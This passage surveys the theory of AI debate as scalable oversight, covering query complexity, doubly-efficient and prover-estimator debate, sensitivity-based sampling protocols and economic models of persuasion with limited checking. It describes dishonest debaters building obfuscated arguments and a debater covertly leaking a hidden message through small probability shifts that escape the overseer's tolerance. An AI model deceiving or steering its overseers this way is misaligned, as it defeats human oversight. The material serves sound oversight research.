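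For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead work back from the output to the input. If the final gate is an AND and Alice says its value is 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, and she says which one. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob has to name one of that gate's inputs that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the overseer reads. This takes one query per layer and one for the input bit. A circuit with 1,000 layers and a million gates would take 1,001 queries, compared with 23 for the written list.

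### Which problems need only a few queries

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the problems in PSPACE/poly are exactly those whose debate query complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the help of an extra string of modest length that depends only on the length of the input.

One half of the proof starts from the original debate proposal, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018. They showed that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, but their judge might have to read the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a round in which Alice carries out the judge's reasoning and writes down every step, and Bob points to a mistake in one of them. The overseer then checks only that step. If judging a debate about a 1,000-bit input takes a circuit of 1,000³ gates, the overseer reads about 33 bits.

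The other half shows that debates with so few queries can't solve anything outside the class. A table of modest length can list everything such an overseer might read and how it would respond, and can serve as the extra string. Together, the two halves mean that an overseer who reads a few dozen bits can settle the same kinds of problems as a judge who reads the entire debate. The result covers only how much the overseer has to read. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, and some of the problems would take a real AI longer than the age of the universe to solve.

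The number of queries can't fall much further. An overseer who makes q queries, choosing each one after seeing the last, has at most 2^q − 1 places where it could look. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, all n bits must be among those places, because otherwise the overseer would give the same verdict on two inputs with different answers. So q must exceed log₂(n). To decide whether 2^20 bits contain an even number of ones, the overseer needs at least 21 queries, and the written list shows that 23 are enough.

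Choosing the queries at random hardly helps. For each of the input's n bits, there are two inputs that differ only in that bit but have different answers. A dishonest debater can argue about one of them exactly as an honest debater would argue about the other, which makes the two transcripts identical. The overseer can then distinguish the two cases only by querying the differing bit. With fewer than log₂(n) − 3 queries, the overseer's possible queries cover less than an eighth of the bits, and its error rate on a suitable mix of such cases is at least 7/16. An overseer who accepts errors up to a third of the time still needs at least 17 queries for 2^20 bits. Random selection helps against a lone prover because nobody else is searching for the error, but in a debate the opponent has already searched for it.

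Nobody has found a quickly solvable problem that needs many more queries than this minimum. Finding one would be hard, because if a problem needed even log₂(n) + 6 queries, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound anyone has proved for a specific problem of this kind is about 5n.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The query model leaves out human judgment, which may take much more effort than reading. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), counts the judgments and also limits the honest debater's computing power. It calls a debate doubly efficient if both the overseer and the honest debater can do their parts with little work. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. In the 2018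 proposal, the honest debater might need exponentially many steps, so a real AI could lose while telling the truth.

The simplest protocol in these proofs is a binary search. One debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation, and the other says whether the error is in the first or second half. They repeat this on the disputed half. After about ten rounds, they have narrowed a computation of 1,000 steps to one step, which the overseer checks. The overseer also has to read every memory state the debaters mention, and these may be long.

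With cross-examination, the first debater writes out all T steps and the second points to one. The overseer reads that step and the earlier results it uses. In both protocols, the overseer consults the oracle at most once, however long the argument is. The protocols work with any oracle (they "relativize"), so the oracle can be a person's judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair.

During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and only the overseer's query goes to a real person. After training, the developer runs the same debates without people and trusts the first AI's output unless the second objects. The first AI can also devise its own method, as long as it writes a justification that people could in principle verify by reading it in full. The debate then covers each step of the justification as well as the work.

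### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell it to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as one. In this version of the protocol, the oracle answers as a randomly chosen person would. When the first debater excludes a study, it must predict what share of people would see a clear flaw in it, for example 75%. If the second debater objects, the overseer asks many people, and the first debater wins if the observed share is close enough to the prediction.

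Small errors in these predictions can add up over many steps, so the proof needs a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. An argument is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every judgment by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by less than Kδ. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024, conference version) contrast a survey's average answer, which a few errors hardly affect, with whether its number of yeses is odd, which a single error can change. Robustness therefore matters again when judgments are uncertain, even with an honest opponent.

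The debate goes through the argument step by step. The first debater states a probability for each step, and a random number then decides the outcome with that probability. Both debaters contribute to the random number without seeing each other's part, so neither can control it. The second debater can stop the debate at any step. The overseer then collects r judgments on that step, and the first debater loses if its stated probability is off by at least 1/(4d), where

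d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × ln(100).

If nobody stops the debate, the outcome of the last step stands. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time.

The number of judgments, r, doesn't depend on the length of the argument. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million judgments. The overseer needs that many because it must detect a discrepancy of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. At one minute per judgment, settling one disputed step would take about 166 working years. To raise the guarantee from 60% to 95% by majority vote, the overseer would have to repeat the debate about 65 times.

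Asking one person about each step of the argument takes only T judgments and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. The formula therefore saves judgments only when an argument has more than about 20 million steps. For the 1,000-claim report, it would require about 20,000 times as many judgments as direct checking. Larger values of K require even more, because r grows with the square of K. In a chain of 1,000 deductions that all have to hold, K can be close to 1,000, and the formula gives about 20 trillion judgments.

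Much of r's size comes from the choice of constants. With d at 15 instead of 150, the same proof still gives the honest debater at least a 54% chance of winning, and r falls to about 199,000. A sharper bound on sampling error would reduce r to about 33,000. The 54% guarantee is weaker, though, so the protocol would need more repetitions. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023), a computer-checked version of the proof, confirms that the protocol is correct but uses different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the constants in the computer-checked version when in doubt.

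An overseer with ten raters could still use the idea, but without the guarantee. With ten answers, the estimated share of people who would agree is accurate to within about 30 percentage points. This is usually enough to distinguish a claim nearly everyone accepts from one nearly everyone rejects, but not 75% agreement from 60%.

### What one check depends on

When judgments are certain, the overseer can settle a long argument with one check, but the proofs assume that one of the two AIs is honest. They give no guarantee if both debaters lie or if the opponent ignores an error. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that exactly one debater was honest. They reasoned that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy, it is the best strategy, and how the judge would treat two liars doesn't matter. But training may not find this strategy, particularly if it rewards only complete honesty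 and gives no credit for lying less.

The honest debater also has to find the error. In the proofs, it does so by repeating the computation and predicting every human judgment correctly. It fails against an obfuscated argument, a case that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to address. An opponent that sometimes misses the error is still useful. If exactly one of the report's 1,000 claims is false, an opponent that finds it 90% of the time is as likely to catch it as a check of 900 claims chosen at random.

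Pointing to a step is useful only if every argument for a false conclusion contains a step that is false on its own. A circuit has this property because each gate has an exact rule. A report in ordinary prose may not, because each sentence can be true under some reading, as the iceberg debate showed. The two forms of cross-examination therefore complement each other, and the 2023 paper's formal definition includes both. The opponent can first question copies to fix what a sentence means and then point to the sentence that is false under that meaning. The opponent must also be able to point to the inferences between sentences, because otherwise a debater could lead the overseer to a wrong answer using only true claims.

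Finally, the check has to be correct, because the whole verdict depends on it. If one specialist as accurate as those in Huang and colleagues' test settled a debate, the verdict would be right only about 61% of the time. An overseer with ten checks could ask nine specialists about the disputed claim and take the majority answer, which would raise the accuracy to about 75% if their mistakes were independent.

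People's mistakes may not be independent, and a dishonest debater can seek them out. If people consistently misjudge one true claim in 1,000, a random check will rarely land on it, but a dishonest debater can dispute that claim and win. Debate therefore depends on how people judge the hardest claim, while random checks depend mostly on how they judge a typical one. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed systematic bias in human judgment as a problem for future work. It was also an open question whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong about a limited set of questions.

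### Winning honestly and still steering the overseer

Even if all these assumptions hold, they protect only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of the Australian research agency CSIRO, examines what else a debate might lead the overseer to believe. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The honest side can prove this with many selections of evidence, all of them accurate. If it keeps choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, the overseer may reach the right verdict but also come to believe that the owner is to blame, although nobody debated that question.

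Holland and colleagues analyze this in the protocol for uncertain judgments. The first debater adds a small amount, Δ, to every probability it reports if the hidden message is "yes" and subtracts Δ if the message is "no". If Δ is below 1/(16d), the shift barely changes the debater's chance of winning, because it is well within the overseer's tolerance. But the shifts affect the outcomes of the steps, and someone who sees enough outcomes can work out the message. The amount of information guaranteed to leak grows in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the message is fully revealed.

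In this model, the leak is very slow. With K = 1, the largest shift Δ in the safe range is 1/2,400, so Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. For a debate of 1,000 steps, that product is less than 0.0002. The bridge example is more worrying than the theorem, because a debater that writes prose can choose its evidence, wording and order much more freely than one that reports probabilities. Holland and colleagues did not test how much people's beliefs would shift.

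A partial remedy is to give the opponent a second kind of objection. Besides disputing one step, it can claim that the first debater's reports have drifted in the same direction over the last W steps. The overseer then estimates the true probability at each of those steps and adds up the signed differences between the reports and its estimates. Random errors mostly cancel, while a steady bias accumulates, so the overseer can detect shifts of about 1/(d√W) or more. A debater that shifts its reports by at least this much wins with probability at most 1/150. An unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true.

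The drift check takes W × 192 × d² × ln(100W) judgments. To catch a shift of 1/(16d), the largest that barely affects the debater's chance of winning, W has to be 256. With K = 1, this comes to about 11 billion judgments, over 560 times as many as for a single disputed step. Smaller shifts need a longer window. A debater could also alternate upward and downward shifts in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the sum close to zero, so the check would miss them.

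## Proofs about arguments whose flaw is hard to find

An opponent can save the overseer almost all the checking by pointing to the false step, but only if it can find that step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where the flaw is. Without a disputed step to check, the overseer must again search 1,000 claims at random.

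### Wrong somewhere

Suppose N is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but finding the two primes would take more computing than either debater has. A dishonest debater still claims that N is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false.

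The honest debater knows this from the test, but it can't name the false claim. If it could keep picking the right range as the ranges narrowed, it would soon have the factor. If it guesses, it will almost certainly dispute a true claim and lose.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater might convince the overseer that errors in a factoring argument are much harder to find than errors in the proof behind the test. They worried more about their physics debates. For every physics question they studied, they could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for the sub-claim and that the sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process.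 After many rounds, it has usually made enough false assumptions to defend the wrong answer, without needing to know which ones are false.

Honest arguments can be as long and fragile as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the same kind of physics. Each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded, and the overseer often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A handful of checks can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one.

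Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. They believed many important decisions have no such argument.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the first AI write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. That argument can be very long. If a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the lowest level has 970,299 claims. A recursive debate expands only one branch at a time, which takes much less writing but makes obfuscation possible.

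### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of her sub-claims is to be true. Each round has four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
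2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. This also fixes a probability for each sub-claim on its own.
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities shows whether they fit his earlier estimate for the current claim. Alice has said whether that estimate was too high, too low or about right, and she earns a reward if she named the direction of an error correctly.
4. Alice picks the sub-claim for the next round.

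In the last round, the overseer's judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He would then give "N is prime" a probability of zero, but each separate claim a probability of 99.9%. Alice can't find the false claim either, so she will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that claim is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she earns almost nothing.

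A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. If her conclusion depends on all 1,000 sub-claims and all of them are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice again earns almost nothing. The protocol can therefore reward honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. For a majority vote with two-thirds in favor, ρ is 4.

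In a debate of d rounds, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she lies, a suitable Bob can keep her average close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit applies even if her arguments are unstable, so the stability condition causes the overseer to miss some true conclusions but not to accept false ones.

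The guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It covers Alice's average over many questions, so she may win with a wrong answer on some of them. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice lies, so a developer would have to retrain Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof allows Bob computing that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round, and this factor is about a billion when q is ten. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but its method uses the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have.

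In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. Irving added that Bob has to know what Alice knows, for instance by being a copy of the same model. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

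In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the prover and estimator on questions about long passages, using Llama models of one to eight billion parameters. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. The larger models showed no clear learning either. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't treat this as a refutation of the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Because the models were so weak, the result mostly shows that the equilibrium isn't easy to reach by training.

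### Rejecting fragile arguments and sampling the rest

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that handles the same class of arguments with stronger guarantees and without probability estimates. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, which makes her lose, or picks one of her sub-claims at random.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have falsely listed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting. A paper that Bob picks at random from her supporting list then has at least a 1/4 chance of being a false entry (1/6 divided by 2/3). He can ignore the papers she listed as opposed, because correcting a mistake there would only strengthen her conclusion. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support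 the claim, one false entry could make her conclusion wrong, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining answers. Call a set of answers a sensitive block if flipping all of them would change the conclusion. Each block is a place where a decisive lie could hide. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how many separate hiding places the argument offers, with a discount for blocks that overlap. To calculate it, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero, and

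maximize the sum of all w_B, so that for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

The maximum is ρ. This is a linear program, and every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the answers instead of the blocks. Give each answer i a weight t_i of at least zero, and

minimize the sum of all t_i, so that the answers in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

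Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the conclusion. Their weights t_i sum to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she lists 50 of 99, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself and ρ is 50. Chen and colleagues' ε-robustness is a special case in which equal weights are enough and ρ is at most 1/ε.

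With unequal weights, the overseer checks the claims that matter most to the conclusion more often. Suppose the conclusion requires one key experiment to be valid, as well as the majority of papers. The experiment is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob then picks the experiment about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1% of the time. If he sampled all 100 claims equally, he would pick the experiment 1% of the time.

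Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the rule for combining answers, a limit on ρ and a number of levels, d. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't lead to the conclusion she is defending.
2. Bob calculates ρ. Alice loses if it is over the limit.
3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the dual weights, and it becomes the current claim.
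4. After d levels, the overseer checks the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

A false claim leads to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so a lying Alice loses a run with probability at least ρ^(−d). The table shows what this means if ρ is 4 and every claim has 99 sub-claims.

| Levels | Lowest-level claims | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for a 95% chance | Chance with ten runs |
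|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1/4 | 11 | 94% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1/16 | 47 | 48% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1/64 | 191 | 15% |

An overseer with ten checks can therefore supervise a shallow argument well, but not a deep one. Rearranging a fragile argument into small pieces doesn't help. If Alice split a chain of 1,024 necessary steps in half ten times, ρ would stay at 2, but the chance of catching a single false step would be 2^(−10), the same as checking one step of the original chain at random.

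Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that each does best by following the rules whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every question, and Bob needs no training against a particular Alice. He doesn't have to know whether any sub-claim is true, only how the conclusion depends on the answers, so an ordinary program could play his part if the rule is simple. This makes the protocol more like well-aimed spot checks than a contest between two experts.

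### Who pays for the extra runs

The overseer makes at most one check per run, or about 190 over the 191 runs in the three-level example. The debaters do the rest of the work. Alice has to answer 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, which is 297 per run and at most about 57,000 over all the runs. Bob has to solve the linear program at every level, which is easy for a majority vote but could be hard for a complicated rule, because 99 answers can form a huge number of sensitive blocks.

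Li and colleagues note that the number of human checks could drop to one if the debaters used doubly-efficient debate on the full tree of sub-claims. The debaters would then have to work through all 970,299 lowest-level claims. That number grows as q^d, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases, although a million short predictions may be feasible for an AI.

The overseer might need to make fewer judgments if Bob can predict them for the simplest claims. Bob could carry out the 191 runs using his own predictions, then send the overseer only a claim where he expects Alice's answer to fail. An honest Alice would pass the overseer's check, since all her answers are correct. But the overseer would again depend on Bob's honesty and skill.

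The model also treats the overseer's answers as correct. An overseer who wrongly fails some correct answers can't reject Alice at her first loss and would have to compare failure rates instead. If the overseer wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, an honest Alice would lose 2% of runs and the most successful liar about 3.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,200 checks. The protocol therefore works best if the overseer's error rate is far below ρ^(−d).

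### Why a cleverer protocol won't help much

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Their proof treats an honest Bob and the overseer as a single checker who sees the whole tree of sub-claims. If the checker asks m questions about the lowest-level claims and every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then however it chooses its questions, some set of answers decides the conclusion and has at most an m/ρ^d chance of including one it asks about. A liar who falsifies exactly the answers in this set looks the same as an honest prover unless the checker asks about one of them.

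To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases, the checker must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, this is 58 questions, about a third of what the protocol uses. The proof counts Bob's questions and the overseer's together, so it shows that between them they must find out at least 58 answers, either by asking the person or by predicting what the person would say, but not that the person must answer 58 questions.

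The proof assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Doing better would require some pattern in human judgment that a protocol could use. For example, the protocol of Chen and colleagues needs only one check because it relies on the oracle being a low-degree polynomial. Nobody expects human judgment to have such a neat form, but Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

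### Should fragile arguments lose?

Both protocols reject some true conclusions because the arguments for them are fragile. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust any argument that depends heavily on individual pieces of evidence when each piece is a fuzzy judgment. Arithmetic supports this view. If an argument needs 1,000 judgments to be right and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them will be right only about 0.004% of the time.

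One objection is that valid mathematical proofs are fragile too, yet mathematicians rightly trust many long ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to debate only the fuzzier sub-claims. A computer can check 1,000 formal steps without using any of the overseer's ten checks. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim in the report.

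Mathematical knowledge may also be less fragile than a single written proof. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) models a proof as a network of claims that support one another in both directions. Errors compound along any one path, but the number of paths can grow so fast that confidence in the whole approaches certainty, which can't happen in a simple chain. However, the model describes how people come to believe proofs and doesn't cover a prover that chooses where to put an error. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) offers weaker support. In Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs, removing any one of the 30 most central entries cuts off at most six of 308,054 others. But an entry can stay connected and still depend on a false lemma, so this doesn't show that proofs survive errors.

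Outside mathematics, how much is lost by rejecting fragile arguments depends on how often an honest AI can find a stable one instead. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But the overseer would have to know that the evidence is independent, which can be difficult. For example, 20 papers might all use the same dataset. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

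Rejection seems reasonable as a rule for training because it pushes the AI toward arguments that people can verify. For a single decision, the overseer should take a rejection to mean that Alice hasn't established her conclusion, not that the conclusion is false. Sometimes neither answer to a question has a stable argument, so an honest debater can't win on either side.

### When the AI knows facts the overseer doesn't

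An AI may also reach a correct answer without having a step-by-step argument for it. Barnes mentions a model that learns to translate a language from untranslated text alone. It may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns in millions of other sentences, yet have no short proof that the translation is right.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's main advantage over people is likely to be learned facts of this kind rather than raw computing power. They therefore study how debaters learn. In each round of their model, the proposer answers a new question, the responder argues against the answer, and the overseer gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer, and they don't know in advance which arguments the overseer will accept.

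Learning can fail if the responder has the wrong goal. In one example, the proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps both until it loses. If the responder's goal is only to minimize its worst-case number of losses, good objections don't help it, because in the worst case it loses every round. The proposer can then keep a wrong answer forever, and on average it is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds. If the responder's goal is instead to minimize the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers in the whole run is at most 1.5.

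Even this goal isn't always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can get half of all answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. The proposer often has to guess which argument will hold up, so it can lose with a correct answer, and a loss is only weak evidence that its answer was wrong. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But their example depends on both cooperating debaters trying to find the right answer, which an overseer can't assume of an untrusted AI.

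Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary training. When a learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes. In debate, if the best learner would make M mistakes with a perfect overseer, k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of k × M mistakes. If M is 20, each wrong verdict could cause something like 20 mistakes. This is another reason to collect fewer judgments and put more resources into each, as Shlegeris suggested.

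The model doesn't cover the translation example, because it defines the correct answer as the one a proposer could defend against every possible reply. Debaters can use it to learn which arguments convince the overseer, but not to learn a fact that no argument could establish. Barnes and Christiano thought people would need grounds to trust how the AI generalizes from its data before they could rely on such a fact.

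## Game theory: which claim to check when the speaker wants a yes

The proofs so far hold whatever the prover's aim. Economists have studied a prover whose one known aim is to get a yes. For example, a job applicant wants the job whether or not they are qualified, and a consultant may want a project approved whether or not it is sound. An overseer who knows the prover's aim can choose the checking rule that works best against such a prover.

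Economists call the prover the speaker and the overseer the listener. In the models below, the listener can usually check only one fact and cannot impose fines or other penalties, so the most a liar can lose is the approval it wanted.

### One check and no penalties

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who knows only how likely each combination of facts is. Some combinations justify a yes. The listener first announces a rule for what to check and how to answer, and the speaker then sends the message most likely to get a yes. The listener checks at most one fact, possibly chosen at random, and answers. The best rule minimizes the chance of a mistake, which is a yes when the facts don't justify it or a no when they do.

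Suppose an employer wants to hire only applicants who did well in both of their last two jobs, but has time to call only one former employer per applicant. Ann did well in both jobs, Ben only in the first and Cal only in the second. By the L-principle, the probabilities of a mistake about Ann, Ben and Cal add up to at least 1 under any rule.

To see why, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all send the message that suits Ann best. If the listener says no, that is a mistake about Ann. If the listener calls the first employer and says yes, Ben would get the same yes, because his first employer would give the same report as Ann's. If the listener calls the second employer and says yes, Cal would get it too. Every outcome is therefore wrong for at least one of the three, so the three probabilities of a mistake add up to at least 1. Ben and Cal may have better messages, but those would only raise their chances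 of an undeserved yes.

The principle also implies that if a problem contains five such trios with no overlap, every rule makes the equivalent of at least five mistakes. A rule that makes exactly five is therefore the best possible.

### Raising the bar for the speaker's best fact

Suppose the two facts are numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker deserves a yes if their sum is at least 1. For example, an AI might report its scores on two tests when the overseer has time to repeat only one.

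| Rule | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Ignore the speaker, check the first number, say yes if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Let the speaker pick the number, say yes if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ask for both numbers, check one at random, say yes if it matches | 1/4 |
| Let the speaker pick the number, say yes if it is at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

Letting the speaker choose the evidence helps only if the listener also raises the bar, because the speaker always picks the higher number. With a bar of z (at least 1/2), the listener wrongly says no when both numbers are below z but add up to at least 1, with probability (2z − 1)²/2. The listener wrongly says yes when one number is above z but the two add up to less than 1, with probability (1 − z)². The total probability of error is smallest at z = 2/3.

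No rule does better, even one that flips a coin. The deserving speakers whom this rule turns away form a triangle with an area of 1/18. Lowering either of such a speaker's numbers by 1/3 gives an undeserving speaker, so each deserving speaker forms a trio with two undeserving ones. By the L-principle, the mistakes across these trios come to at least 1/18. Two more sets of trios, which don't overlap with these or each other, bring the minimum to 3/18, or 1/6.

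### Asking about two facts and checking one

In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are three yes-or-no facts, each true half the time, and the speaker deserves a yes if at least two are true. The best rule without randomizing is to say yes if the speaker can show that fact 1 or fact 2 is true. This rule is wrong when only fact 1 or only fact 2 is true, which is two of the eight possible cases, so its error rate is 1/4. The listener would do just as well by ignoring the speaker and always checking fact 1.

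Choosing which fact to check by coin flip lowers the share of mistakes to 3/16. The speaker names two facts it says are true, and the listener checks one of them at random. A deserving speaker always passes. A speaker with only one true fact also has to name a false one, so it passes half the time. This happens in three of the eight cases, which gives 1.5 mistakes out of eight on average. Because the speaker could be caught on either named fact, the listener learns more than whether the fact it checks is true.

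Checking a claim at random helps most when a single fact means little by itself. Suppose a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts with equal probability, the best fixed rule is wrong in 9% of cases. If the judge instead asks the lawyer for both accounts and checks one at random, the error rate falls to 5%. But if the lawyer must show that the two accounts agree, the judge can do no better than always saying no, which is wrong 10% of the time.

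Randomizing doesn't help in the two-number problem. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that it never helps with two uniformly distributed numbers when higher is always better and averaging two undeserving combinations never gives a deserving one. They also prove that with two facts and finitely many combinations, the listener never needs any randomization more complicated than flipping a fair coin.

With two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let δ be the share of speakers who deserve a yes. Saying no to everyone is wrong with probability δ. Asking for both facts and checking one at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because every undeserving speaker must lie about at least one fact. The smaller of these two numbers is at most 1/3.

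This guarantee depends on the check covering half the facts. If the listener checks ten of 1,000 claims at random, a liar may pass 99% of the time, and the same reasoning guarantees only a mistake rate below about 49.8%. A listener who checks nothing can already keep the mistake rate to 50% by always giving the answer that is right more often.

### Limiting which evidence counts

Often the speaker presents its evidence and the listener reacts. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give an example with five independent facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The speaker deserves a yes if at least three facts support it, but it can show only two. If the listener accepts any two supporting facts, it wrongly says yes in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those with exactly two supporting facts.

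The listener can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and saying yes only if the speaker shows two supporting facts from the same group. The listener still sees only two facts, both chosen by the speaker. A speaker with three supporting facts always has such a pair, but a speaker with exactly two has one in only four cases out of ten, so mistakes fall to 4 in 32, the lowest possible. Before an AI picks which pair of experiments to present, an overseer could likewise decide which pairs would support a recommendation.

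Randomizing what to check has no value in this version. Random checks discourage lying about facts the listener might not see, but here the speaker proves everything it relies on.

A fixed order can also make the speaker's choice more informative. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) describes a seller who can prove the quality of only one attribute of a product and always proves the first good one on a list. If the seller proves the fourth attribute, the buyer can infer that the first three are bad. The seller has no reason to skip a good attribute, because proving a later one would make a worse impression.

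### When one random check reveals everything

Under some conditions, a single check can reveal all the facts. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a job candidate whose salary depends on the employer's estimate of their combined math and coding skills. The employer can test only one skill. It asks the candidate for the ratio between the two, then picks one to test at random, with each skill's probability equal to its reported share of the total.

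Suppose the candidate has 6 points of math skill and 2 of coding skill. An honest candidate reports that math makes up three-quarters of the total. The employer then tests math with probability 3/4 and coding with probability 1/4, and infers a total of 8 from either result. If the candidate instead claims equal skills, the employer is equally likely to test either one, and infers a total of 12 from the math test or 4 from the coding test, which average 8. Any other false ratio also gives an average of at most 8, so the candidate can't raise the expected estimate by lying.

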